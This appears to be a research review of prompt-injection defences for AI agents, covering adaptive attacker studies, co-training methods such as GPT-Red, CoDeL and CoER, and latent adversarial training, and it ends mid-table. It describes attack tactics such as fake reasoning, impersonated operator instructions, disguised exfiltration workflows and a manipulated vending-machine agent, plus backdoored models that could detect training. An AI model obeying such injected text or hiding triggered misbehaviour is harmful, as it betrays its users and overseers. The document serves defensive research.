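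Browser agents have since improved. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if the scenarios were a random sample, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%. The result is still far better than the earlier ones, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that every trained model is easy to attack.

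### A new goal

There is less evidence about new goals, mainly because few experiments change only the attacker's goal. AutoSafe still helped with harms left out of its training, but it was not tested against an adaptive attacker.

The public competition used goals close to the user's own task. In one scenario, the user asks for urgent emails and the attacker wants the agent to mark an important one as read, so that the user misses a deadline. Training against attacks that steal private data might not prepare an agent for this, since email assistants routinely mark emails as read. The organisers left the comparison between such goals and more conspicuous ones to future work.

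Differences between models show why a developer shouldn't generalise from one attack goal. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, tested language models against one another in 21 scenarios, each with its own task and test of failure. In one, the attacker tries to extract a password from the defending model. In another, it forges a change to a reviewer's score so that the defending model accepts an academic paper.

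| Defending model | Revealed the password | Accepted the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 60 | 26 of 60 |

Opus would have looked perfectly safe if tested only on forged approvals, and Gemini would have looked fairly safe if tested only on passwords. Jain and colleagues chose these scenarios for a larger test because the first results had differed so much, but the pattern held in the new runs. The scenarios differ in the attacker's tactics as well as the goal, so we can't tell from them how much the goal alone matters.

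### A new form of persuasion

An attacker can keep the same goal and point of entry and change only how the text persuades the model. Against StruQ and the other trained defences, Nasr and colleagues' attacker mostly wrote text that looked like instructions from the system's operator. Other successful attacks described the harmful action as a routine step the agent had to finish before doing the user's task. A model that has learned to resist commands to abandon its task may not recognise this as an attack, because the harmful instruction looks like part of the work.

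Of the 27 strategies in the public competition, fake reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%. The attacker writes text that resembles the model's private reasoning, and the model continues from it as if it were its own. Most models in the competition ran with reasoning turned off, so the organisers weren't sure the trick would work with it on. OpenAI's automated attacker also found the trick, and it worked against models that do reason. According to Wallace and colleagues, the attacker began with crude orders to ignore earlier instructions and found fake reasoning only later in its training, so training a model against only the early attacks would have left fake reasoning out.

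A single attack template can work across many scenarios and models. One competitor wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, and they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A developer who had listed entry points and goals separately for each scenario could have missed this shared weakness.

A defense against one form of persuasion may not work against another. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the defending models' instructions, telling them to trust the main task over later additions that contradicted it. In two scenarios based on false authority, successful attacks fell from 23 of 90 to none. The number of leaked passwords stayed at 18 of 45. Jain and colleagues changed the prompt rather than the training, but adversarial training on forged authority could easily leave the same gap.

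Nasr and colleagues reviewed the attacks found by their evolutionary search and noticed no strategy that was completely new to the literature or the internet. A developer could have known about impersonation and false prerequisites, and trained on some examples, without covering the wording that eventually worked. KataGo's developer had the same difficulty with attacks that used rings of stones.

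### More search effort

Jain and colleagues measured how further attempts affected attack success, with everything else fixed. They let the attacking model try up to 15 times and see how the defender had responded to each attempt. On the first attempt, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and 1.0% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a test that stopped there would have found almost no successful attacks. Within 15 attempts, the rates reached 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and they were still rising. In their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Jain and colleagues give a range of 8.3% to 19.0%.

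Developers now publish some results for repeated attack attempts. The figures below come from VentureBeat's report on the graphical interface and from tests by the security firm Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The tests differ, so only the last two rows are directly comparable.

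| Model | One attempt (%) | Repeated attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 33.6 within 10; 63 within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8 | 78.6 within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5 | 5.5 within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2 | 2.0 within 15 |

It is tempting to work out the later figures from the first. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

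$$P(k)=1-(1-p)^k.$$

If attempts were independent, Opus 4.5's single-attempt attack success rate of $p=0.047$ would imply rates of 38% for 10 attempts and 99% for 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Attempts are evidently not independent, probably because attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others. Developers therefore can't calculate the 100-attempt rate from the single-attempt rate and have to measure it by making 100 attempts.

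Whether an attack is found also depends on the kind of search. Nasr and colleagues compared people with an automated evolutionary search on 29 scenarios that both had attacked. The automated search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries, whereas at least one person succeeded in every scenario. This compares one run of a program with a group that may have included hundreds of people per scenario. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the automated search. Still, a developer who had relied on the automated search would have wrongly judged nearly a third of the scenarios safe.

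Attackers in larger competitions haven't run out of ideas. In the competition with 41 scenarios, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate for every model. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 0.5% of attempts succeeding, but attackers still succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in all 37 scenarios. In an earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, over 60,000 of 1.8 million attacks on agents built from 22 models succeeded.

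### Several turns instead of one

In Jain and colleagues' main experiment, every attempt opened a new session, so the attacker had information from earlier attempts but the defender didn't. The increase over 15 rounds therefore came from the attacker's search across separate attempts, not from the effects of a long conversation.

Giving the defender a memory of earlier rounds reduced successful attacks from 31 of 54 to 17 of 54 in three scenarios. With instructions rewritten to suit a continuing conversation, the attacker succeeded only eight times. One explanation is that an attack is easier to detect when the defender has a record of the failed attempts before it.

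An attacker may do better by building up gradually instead of opening with an obvious attempt. *AgentLAB* (2026), a benchmark for attacks over long interactions, notes that single-turn attacks often fail against modern agents and cites newer methods that get past safeguards over several turns. An attacker targeting the email assistant might establish a false working relationship in early messages, then refer back to it when asking for the invoices. Training examples that each contain one suspicious email would not show the assistant this pattern.

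There is little evidence on whether training against single-turn attacks also protects against multi-turn ones. The public competition allowed only one turn. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests with jailbreak attackers that adapt over multiple turns, which the developers held out of training and describe as "quite different" from the training attackers. Astra resisted them better than earlier models did, which is encouraging. But the score counts a failure if any of a given number of attacks works, so it doesn't separate the effect of a longer conversation from that of more attempts.

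### Stored attacks and familiar attackers

A static attack set can understate the danger even if every attack in it once worked. When Jain and colleagues replayed the texts from 62 successful runs, the attacks worked again in 67% of trials on the same model but in only 12% on the other two models. Someone testing a new model with attacks collected from another could mistake poor transfer for robustness, as Shi and colleagues nearly did with Gemini 2.5.

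How well stored attacks work depends heavily on which model they were collected from. In the public competition, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, a much more vulnerable model, worked on Opus. A set drawn mostly from weak models will therefore make a strong model look safer than it is. The organisers planned to write new scenarios for each round, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026.

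Adaptive tests can have a similar problem if the attacker resembles the one used in training. Wallace and colleagues report that their automated attacker's success rate fell with successive OpenAI models and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. On a Gray Swan benchmark, however, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, was hardly better than its predecessor. Schneier on Security quotes figures showing that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 20.0% of cases, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.5. The two tests count attempts differently, so their percentages aren't comparable, but only the first shows a clear improvement. Training may have done more to reduce the weaknesses that OpenAI's attacker tends to find than those that other attackers find.

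The same caution applies to Astra, because OpenAI used the automated attacker's approach both to train the model and to test its resistance to indirect prompt injection. OpenAI reports that the failure rate in that test fell to 0.21% per attempt, from 3.77% for the previous model, and says it preserved Astra's ability to do legitimate tasks. A separate test of stored jailbreaks is somewhat more informative about new attacks, because half its prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data.

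### How much effort an attack takes

All of these tests favour the attacker. Competitors could see the agent's conversation and knew which harmful action to aim for. Nasr and colleagues gave their reinforcement-learning attacker a description of each defence and assumed ample computing power. They say they aimed to test whether the defences work rather than how hard they are to break. Their 96% for Meta SecAlign is the share of tasks on which a persistent search eventually succeeded, not the share of malicious emails that would succeed.

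The attacks did not need very large budgets, though. The median successful search took 37 queries against Meta SecAlign, compared with 14 against the untrained Llama model. Training measurably slowed the attacker, but a program can easily make the extra queries. Most searches gained little after 100 to 200 queries, and the best human attacker needed as few as 50. Shi and colleagues' triggers for the undefended Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10 each.

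A more serious limitation is that the tests give attackers feedback. When Jain and colleagues gave an attacker 15 attempts in each of 36 runs but hid its earlier attempts and the responses, it never succeeded. An attacker that could see that history succeeded 13 times. A stranger who emails someone's assistant usually can't read its reply, so real attacks may fail much more often than the tests suggest.

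The stranger can get around this by practising on their own copy of the assistant. The replay experiment suggests that a finished attack often works again on the same model, although the researchers replayed whole sequences of attempts, and a single email would be less likely to succeed. Wallace and colleagues tried a similar approach on a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Their automated attacker practised on a simulation, then got the real agent to cut a price to $0.50, order an expensive item and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

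These figures don't measure how often attacks succeed in everyday use, which also depends on how many people try and what other safeguards are in place. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes this point about the 3.77% figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. With extra safeguards, the 200-attempt success rate against Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface fell from 78.6% to 57.1%. Even a small rate can matter when the attacker chooses how many assistants to target. If an attacker wrote one email and sent it to 10,000 assistants, with a 0.2% chance of success against each, the attack would succeed against 20 of them on average.

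## Generating new attacks during training

StruQ and Meta SecAlign trained on attacks fixed in advance, and both failed once an attacker could search for new wording. Developers can instead run the search during training, as PGD does for photographs. A second language model looks for attacks on the current version of the agent, the agent trains on those attacks, and the second model then has to find different ones.

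### The training loop

GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, learned through a loop of this kind. Wallace and colleagues begin each round with an ordinary task, such as summarising an email. They set where the attacker may write and what it must achieve, such as getting the agent to send a secret key to an outside address. The attacker writes an injection, tries it on the agent, reads what the agent did and revises the text.

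Automatic checks reject the attacker's final version if it breaks the rules, for example by exceeding a length limit. Otherwise, the agent does the task with the injection in place. A program or another model then judges whether the attack succeeded and whether the agent finished the user's task. Reinforcement learning uses these results to update both models, making the attacker more likely to write injections that work and the agent more likely to ignore them and finish the task.

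Updating the attacker during training seems to help. Wallace and colleagues trained agents against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could test and revise its attempts, and an attacker that learned during training. Agents trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out tests, in which a user's message tries to override the developer's instructions.

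The loop can also fail because of either the attacker or the agent. In early experiments with a single agent to attack, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies, so Wallace and colleagues trained it against many agents with different weaknesses. The agent can lose its resistance to an old attack while it learns to resist the latest one, as Gleave's simulated runner lost its ability to face an ordinary opponent. A developer can reduce this risk by storing earlier attackers and reusing them during training.

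### CoDeL: searching for attacks that take effect late

In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) first tested how much existing defences depend on an attack being conspicuous. They rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks by hand, keeping the attacker's goal, the position of the text and the tool it was meant to trigger. The new versions presented the harmful action as part of a plausible workflow, so the agent made several reasonable tool calls before doing anything wrong. For the email assistant, this could be a "month-end procedure" that starts with listing invoices and checking totals, and ends with sending copies to an outside address.

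Rewriting the attacks raised their success rate against Meta SecAlign from 6.2% to 20.8% (from three scenarios to ten). Against TSGuard, a separate model that checks an agent's steps, the rate rose from 8.3% to 54.2%. Changing how the attacks were presented was therefore enough to defeat much of the protection, even though the developer would have listed the same entry point and goal for both versions.

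CoDeL looks for such attacks automatically. If an injection appears at step $t_{\text{inj}}$ and the agent first departs from its task at step $t_{\text{dev}}$, the delay is $t_{\text{dev}}-t_{\text{inj}}$. Yang and colleagues divide this by the length of the run to get a number between 0 and 1. They arrange possible attacks in a tree that branches by when the injection appears, then by method, then by exact wording. At each fork $u$, the search takes the branch $v$ with the highest value of

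$$\frac{N_v^{\text{succ}}}{N_v}\,\tilde\Lambda_v+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_u}{N_v}},$$

where $N_v$ is the number of attacks tried on that branch, $N_v^{\text{succ}}$ is the number that worked, $\tilde\Lambda_v$ is their average delay, $N_u$ is the number tried at the fork, and $C$ is about 1.4. The first term favours attacks that succeed often and late. The second favours branches the search has rarely tried. After 20 attempts at a fork, a branch with four successes in ten and an average delay of 0.5 scores about 0.97. A branch that failed twice scores about 1.73, so the search gives that one another chance.

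A fixed language model, GLM-5.2, writes the attacks, so only the search tree changes on the attacker's side. The tree starts from 20 attack patterns that the researchers wrote by hand, such as impersonating an authority or making up an error and suggesting a harmful fix. In each round, the search tries 15 attacks per task.

The agent first learns by imitating successful runs and corrected versions of runs in which an attack succeeded. In reinforcement learning, it then starts from the point where an injection appears and generates eight responses. Each response gets separate scores for safety, progress on the user's task and correct formatting. A quarter of the training prompts contain no attack, so that the agent keeps practising ordinary work, and the rest use newly found attacks. Yang and colleagues limit forgetting by penalising large departures from the previous round's model.

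On AgentDojo, this lowered the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, from 36.4% to 4.2%. The share of attacked tasks that the agent completed without obeying the attacker rose from 43.2% to 83.1%. On Llama-3.1-8B, attacks succeeded more often after CoDeL training (5.1%) than after training with Meta SecAlign's method (2.5%), but the CoDeL agent completed 82% of ordinary tasks, compared with 46% for the SecAlign agent.

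The search accounts for only part of the gain. Imitation alone lowered the rate on Qwen to 14.4%, and the full method with a static attack set instead of the search lowered it to 9.7%. Rewarding success but ignoring delay gave 7.0%. These tests used AgentDojo's own attacks, which resemble the static set, so the search may add more against less familiar attacks than these results show.

The training curves show why a static set of attacks stops being useful. With the attacks fixed, their success rate fell from 40.4% to 4.5% in three rounds, which left the agent little to learn from later rounds. When the attacks and the agent both changed, the rate fell more slowly, from 29.4% to 3.2% over ten rounds. When Yang and colleagues froze the agent, the search raised the attacks' success rate from 27.3% to 66.2%.

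### CoER: training the attacker too

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) updates the attacker's weights as well as the agent's. Both start from Qwen3.5-9B. The attacker can inject text at several points during one task and see how the agent reacts between injections. Against the untrained agent, a trained attacker succeeded in 38.8% of cases with this feedback and 29.6% without it.

An attacker that never succeeds has almost nothing to learn from, so Zhang and colleagues first had it imitate 3,995 successful attack conversations produced by two larger models. Co-training then used about 12,700 task configurations, a quarter of them without attacks. The attacker earned 1 for a success and 0.05 for a failed but correctly formatted attempt. The agent's reward was

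$$R_D=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if it finished the task and the attack failed}\\ -0.2 & \text{if it did not finish the task and the attack failed}\\ -1 & \text{if the attack succeeded.}\end{cases}$$

If $s$ is the share of runs the agent completes safely and $a$ is the attack success rate, its average reward is $1.2s-0.8a-0.2$. An agent that abandons every task gets −0.2, so attempting tasks yields a higher reward if there are more than two safe completions for every three successful attacks. The untrained agent already had about as many safe completions as successful attacks, so it had little incentive to become safe by abandoning every task.

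In 40% of the attacked runs, the current attacker faced the current agent. In another 25%, the current agent faced a stored attacker, and in 25% the current attacker faced a stored agent. The remaining 10% used fixed attack templates. After co-training, Zhang and colleagues had the stored attackers attack two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They kept runs in which the stronger models finished the task safely, and trained the agent to imitate 5,760 demonstrations.

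The table gives results on 1,187 test cases, averaged over three evaluations. The attacker came from co-training and was no longer being trained, but it still adapted its text within each task.

| Training | Attack success rate (%) | Tasks completed safely (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 | 39.6 |
| Fixed attack templates | 31.0 | 46.7 |
| Co-training without stored opponents | 28.1 | 52.9 |
| Co-training with stored opponents | 25.8 | 54.8 |
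| The same, then imitation of teachers | 0.2 | 76.2 |

Co-training alone left a quarter of the attacks working, only about five percentage points fewer than training on fixed templates. Stored opponents accounted for about two of those points, a difference so small that another training run might not reproduce it. Most of the improvement came from imitation.

Co-training still contributed to the imitation stage. When Zhang and colleagues repeated that stage with demonstrations recorded under fixed attacks and an agent that had skipped co-training, the attack success rate was 15.0%. Switching to demonstrations recorded under the co-trained attackers lowered the rate to 6.0%, starting from a co-trained agent alone lowered it to 9.0%, and making both changes lowered it to 0.3%.

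The teachers were also much safer than the student to begin with. The same attacker succeeded in only 0.4% of cases against GLM-5.2, which supplied about four fifths of the demonstrations. CoER therefore partly copies robustness that another developer had already achieved. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on teachers, and it would be a serious obstacle for a developer whose own model is the strongest available.

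### New attackers against the finished agent

In Go, a defence that beat every attacker it had trained against lost to attackers trained afterwards. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test by freezing their finished agent and continuing to train an attacker against it. The attacker's success rate peaked at 0.59%, so their agent held up far better than the Go defence.

However, that attacker may have been unable to improve. It started with a success rate of 0.36%, so it rarely received the reward it needed to learn what worked. Using a variety of attackers produced more successes. When four stored attackers each made two attempts on every case, at least one attempt succeeded in 5.0% of cases, compared with 0.3% for the first attempt alone.

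GPT-5.4, an outside attacker, did better still. Zhang and colleagues had it write injections for AgentLAB, a benchmark whose types of attack goal were absent from CoER's training, and allowed at most one rewrite after a failure. The attack success rate was 37.4% for the untrained agent, 15.8% after co-training and 14.1% after imitation. The imitation stage had almost eliminated successes by the familiar attacker, but it lowered GPT-5.4's success rate by only 1.7 percentage points.

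Unfamiliar data alone doesn't explain the difference. On InjecAgent, also left out of training, imitation cut the success rate of fixed attacks with an added override command from 17.4% to 2.0%. AgentLAB combined new goals with a new attacker that could respond to failure, so either the goals or the attacker could be responsible. Zhang and colleagues warn that an attacker built from the same model as the agent may miss weaknesses that a different model would find.

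### What "unseen" means

Studies of co-training often report success against "unseen" attacks, but they use the word for very different tests. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on whole attack strategies that were left out of training. Its system generates simulated workplaces, such as a hospital billing system, and finds places where an attacker could plant text. It then puts a harmful instruction inside one of six prepared wrappers. The attacks stay fixed during training, so *ToolHazard* does not use co-training, but it does test whether robustness to some strategies transfers to others.

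Mou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on three attack wrappers and tested it on the other three. The attack success rate fell from 37.2% to 26.9%, close to the 25.5% they got by training on all six. Most of this improvement came from learning the task, since a control model trained on the same kind of work without any attacks reached 28.8%. Compared with that control, training on three wrappers lowered the success rate on the other three by less than two points, and training on all six lowered it by only about three.

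The held-out wrappers also resembled the trained ones. In one training wrapper, the attacker impersonates the user and says that the agent must do something else before the original task. One held-out wrapper is nearly the same message, followed by an example of the tool call the attacker wants.

Attack training helped more on AgentDojo, where it lowered the same model's rate from 27.1% after clean training to 18.3%. But that model had trained on all six wrappers, and Mou and colleagues say AgentDojo uses one of them. The result shows that resistance to a familiar strategy can carry over to new tools, which is easier than resisting a new strategy.

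Yang and colleagues tested CoDeL on AutoDojo and ASPI, two collections of attacks that adapt to the agent under test. Both are built on AgentDojo, where the agent had trained, so the test used new attacks in a familiar setting.

| Test | New to the agent | Familiar from training | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoDeL on AutoDojo | Attacker and wording | AgentDojo setting | 8.1 |
| CoDeL on ASPI | Attacker and wording | AgentDojo setting | 12.4 |
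| ToolHazard, three wrappers held out | Strategies and simulated workplaces | General form of the task and attack | 26.9 |
| CoER, attacker trained further | Attacks learned after the agent was frozen | The attacker's earlier versions and the domains | 0.6 at most |
| CoER on AgentLAB | Attacker and types of goal | Some tools and environments | 14.1 |

The models and the number of attempts differ between rows, so the table doesn't rank the defences. None of the rows covers an attack that is new in every respect.

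Training might still prepare an agent for a new attack if it is made of old parts. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2026) applies this idea to jailbreaks, and Zhang and colleagues cite it for using "compositional jailbreak dictionaries" in safety training. CoDeL's search similarly refines and combines its 20 starting patterns. The attacks that broke published defences also fit the idea, since Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among them.

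But an agent that has seen the parts of an attack may not recognise the combination. ToolHazard's held-out wrappers reused much of the content of the trained ones, and attack training still added little protection. A search that produces many combinations during training could do better than three fixed wrappers, but only if it finds the combinations attackers use.

### Why Meta SecAlign scores better here

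In Yang and colleagues' tests, adaptive attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign 18.9% of the time on AutoDojo and 17.5% on ASPI. Nasr and colleagues reached a 96% success rate. Almost everything about the two tests differed, so we can infer little from the gap about which result is right.

First, the two groups tested different models. Nasr and colleagues attacked the released version with 70 billion parameters, whose training included no tool calls. Yang and colleagues applied the same training method to much smaller models, using the same data splits as for CoDeL, so they trained their models in the setting where they tested them.

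The amount of search also affects the success rate. Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 queries per task, and a limit of ten would have missed most of their successful attacks. AutoDojo and ASPI also adapt to the defence, but a success rate from one search procedure can't be converted into a rate for another.

An attack success rate can also be low because the agent does little. Zhang and colleagues found that an adaptive attack succeeded only 9.7% of the time against an 8-billion-parameter Meta SecAlign model, but the model completed just 13.4% of ordinary tasks. An agent that can't carry out its user's instructions will often fail to carry out an attacker's. The attacker had also trained against a different model, which made its attacks less well suited to this one.

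Comparisons within one study are more informative. CoDeL's rate was 57% lower than Meta SecAlign's on AutoDojo and 29% lower on ASPI. This is good evidence that CoDeL improves on Meta SecAlign against those attackers, but it doesn't show how CoDeL would perform against an attacker that makes 800 queries per task.

### Retraining from one model to the next

Wallace and colleagues write that developers commonly reward models for resisting attacks written by people, generated by other models or seen in real use. They cite work by Anthropic as one example. Such collections of attacks are limited in size.

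OpenAI has used successive versions of its automated attacker to train every production model since GPT-5.2. It trained GPT-Red, starting from GPT-5.5, against a range of earlier models, using about as much computation as it spends on reinforcement learning for one of its recent production models. Wallace and colleagues expect each more robust model to give the next attacker a harder target to train against.

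The cycle has produced progress against attacks that OpenAI's own attacker didn't write. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a collection that people had written for a 2025 competition, although the automatic scoring wrongly counted one as a success. However, nobody had adapted those attacks to GPT-5.6. GPT-Red found more working attacks than human competitors when both targeted GPT-5.1, but Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses.

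Waiting for the next release leaves users exposed, so a developer may want to patch the current model after seeing a few successful attacks. Yang and colleagues mention COPA, a method that keeps updating an agent as new injections arrive. CoDeL might also work for this, since it trains only a small set of added weights. One full run took about 14 hours on eight GPUs, and calls to the attacking model cost about $20. A developer could add an observed attack to the 20 starting patterns and let the search produce variations, which should reduce the risk that the model learns only the exact text that got through.

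### What the developer still has to choose

With co-training, developers don't have to write each attack, but they still set the limits within which the attacker works. GPT-Red is allowed to alter one tool response or a set of unprivileged files, but not the user's own instruction file. A developer who lets the attacker write only in emails could run co-training indefinitely without producing a malicious calendar invitation.

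ToolHazard automates part of this choice. It looks for free-text fields that one tool can write to and another can read, then keeps those the agent will encounter during its task. A developer who had overlooked the calendar's description field could find it this way. However, ToolHazard can only search environments that someone has supplied or generated, and Mou and colleagues note that theirs cover only the domains in two existing task collections.

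The developer also chooses the attacker's goals. OpenAI's examples include leaking private data, running untrusted code and deleting a directory. If no goal involves marking an urgent email as read, the attacker gets no reward for finding a way to do it. CoER gives its attacker more direction, including the tool call or output it should try to produce.

The attacker's starting skill also affects what it finds. CoER's attacker beat the untrained agent 38.8% of the time before its own training, 49.6% after imitating successful attacks and 65.7% after co-training. The attacks it imitated came from two models, and CoDeL's 20 patterns came from attacks researchers already knew. Both searches can move beyond their starting points, but they may never find a strategy very different from the initial examples.

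Finally, the judge determines what both sides learn. CoER uses programs that inspect the agent's actions or the final state of its tools, while CoDeL uses language models. When Yang and colleagues removed the safety score from CoDeL's reward, the attack success rate rose from 4.2% to 23.7%. Removing the progress score reduced the share of attacked tasks that the agent completed safely from 83.1% to 49.2%. If a judge missed one kind of harm, training would reward the agent for finishing the task even when it also did what the attacker wanted, and the effect would be less visible.

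## Defences that need less knowledge of the attack

A developer who trains an attacker alongside an agent still decides where the attacker can insert text and what it should achieve. Other defences try to avoid specifying attacks at all. Diffusion purification, for example, removes small changes from images before they are classified. For language models and agents, the main options are to train the model against changes to its internal activations, which may cover inputs nobody has found, or to restrict the surrounding system so that a successful attack does little harm.

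### Attacking activations instead of inputs

A neural network works in layers, and its activations are the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Latent adversarial training (LAT) alters these activations during training and leaves the input alone. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, divide the model into two parts. The first, $f_{\theta_1}$, turns an input $x_i$ into activations, and the second, $g_{\theta_2}$, turns activations into an output. Training then solves

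$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_p\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to the activations, $\varepsilon$ limits its size, and $y_i$ is the correct output. Ordinary adversarial training adds the change to $x_i$ instead. Activations, unlike words, can shift by small amounts, so LAT can use PGD on a language model and avoid GCG's expensive search through text.

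Casper and colleagues use changes to the model's activations as stand-ins for inputs the developer hasn't thought of. They don't expect real attackers to change activations directly. Suppose the email assistant represents an order to forward invoices in roughly the same way whether the order arrives in an email, in a calendar invitation or in French. A single change to the activations could then stand for all three, and for many other texts with the same effect, without the developer writing any of them. This depends on the hypothesis that inner layers represent inputs in a more compressed and abstract form.

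The objective also gives a conditional guarantee. If an unforeseen input $x'$ moves the activations by no more than $\varepsilon$, meaning $\lVert f_{\theta_1}(x')-f_{\theta_1}(x)\rVert_p\le\varepsilon$, the set of allowed changes includes its effect. The loss on $x'$ then can't exceed the inner maximum for $x$, provided both inputs call for the same output. But nobody can measure how far an unknown attack moves the activations, and the bounds that Dai and colleagues proved for unforeseen attacks have the same limitation. The set also includes activations that no real input could produce, so the model may have to resist changes that can't occur.

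### A failure that no search of inputs can find

Even a developer who understood the model perfectly would miss some failures. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, illustrates this with an example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In the example, a model behaves well unless its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a mathematical challenge. Hubinger (2019) describes the example in more detail in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*.

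The model can easily recognise the factors by multiplying them, but an adversary who wants to trigger the failure has to find them, which nobody is known to have done. Adversarial training will therefore never include them, although somebody may publish them after the model is in use. The same problem arises with any condition that is easier to recognise than to produce. Hubinger also suggests that a model could use the date to tell whether it is still in training.

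Christiano's solution is to let the adversary describe a situation, such as "The input contains the factors of RSA-2048", without constructing the input. LAT also avoids constructing the input, by changing the model's activations directly. Suppose an activation $u$ is 1 when the input contains the factors and 0 otherwise, and the model misbehaves whenever $u$ exceeds 0.5. The adversary can't factor RSA-2048, so $u=0$ on every input it can write. But adding 0.6 to $u$ triggers the misbehaviour without any factoring, and training can then penalise it.

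A search limited to $\varepsilon=0.3$ would miss this failure. A model could also compute the check in such a scrambled way that only a very large change would trigger it. Casper and colleagues clip the altered activations to the range of ordinary ones so that the search avoids meaningless values. They take that range over all the neurons together, so the search can still activate a neuron that has always been inactive.

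Raising the limit $\varepsilon$ creates a different problem, because some activations could correspond to a belief that the developer wants the bad action, as Shah and colleagues warn. In the email assistant, a large enough change might represent a real request from the user to forward the invoices, which the assistant should obey. A developer can keep emails with legitimate instructions out of ordinary adversarial training, but nobody can easily tell what a change to thousands of activations means, and $\varepsilon$ limits only its size. Christiano's version needs a similar restriction, because no model could behave well in a situation described only as one where it misbehaves.

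### Tests on failures left out of training

Casper and colleagues tested LAT on new attacks and on trojans. A trojan, or backdoor, is a behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. They planted eight trojans in a ResNet-50 image classifier, then trained it for one pass through clean ImageNet photographs, using ordinary adversarial training, LAT or random changes to the activations. Finally, they tested the trained models on the eight triggers and on 18 attacks from Kaufmann and colleagues' collection, leaving out FGSM and PGD because those were too similar to the training attacks.

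Since making a model more robust often lowers its ordinary accuracy, they trained with many values of $\varepsilon$ and compared the best combinations of robustness and accuracy that each method reached. All the best combinations came from LAT. Against the new attacks, LAT's improvement over the starting model was 68% greater than ordinary adversarial training's, measured by the area under the curve through each method's best combinations. It was also 68% greater for triggers pasted onto the image as patches, but only 1.5% greater for triggers that were natural features of the scene. Most of the saved models from ordinary adversarial training were less robust to the new attacks than the starting model.

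The comparison makes every method look better than it would in practice, because it selects the best models using the attacks that were supposed to be unknown. A developer would have to choose both a model and a layer for LAT without that information. Casper and colleagues report that LAT is sensitive to the choice of layer. They compared layers by clean and robust performance, and chose a late layer for images but early ones for text.

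The gains on text were smaller and less consistent. For a classifier that detects descriptions of people being injured, LAT's improvements were about 1% greater than those from attacking the first layer alone, for both human-written attacks and trojans. In another experiment, Llama-2-7B was trained only on desirable text to make it forget harmful text and eight trojans. LAT removed the same trojans better than the simpler method on one dataset and worse on another. Every method had some settings that entrenched a trojan further. More generally, training has left in place hidden triggers that testers did not know about.

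### Aiming at a known kind of harm

A developer who knows which behaviour to prevent can give the search inside the model a more definite aim. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, call this targeted LAT. For each prompt, they supply a good response $y_i$ and a harmful one $\tilde y_i$, and the search looks for

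$$\delta_i^*=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,\tilde y_i\big).$$

Latent adversarial training searches for the change to a model's internal activations that makes the harmful response most likely. It then trains the weights to produce the good response with that change still in place. Sheshadri and colleagues usually altered activations at four layers, with a separate limit on the size of the change at each. They altered only the activations at the prompt's tokens, because changes at the response's tokens could produce the harmful answer directly.

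They applied this to Llama-3-8B, using harmful requests paired with refusals. One model had only refusal training, which pushes it towards the refusal and away from the harmful answer. The other was also trained against attacks on its word embeddings (the numbers that represent each token at the first layer) and on its deeper activations. The table shows the success rates of six kinds of jailbreak attempt.

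| Attack | Original model (%) | Refusal training (%) | With embedding and latent attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6 | 0 | 0 |
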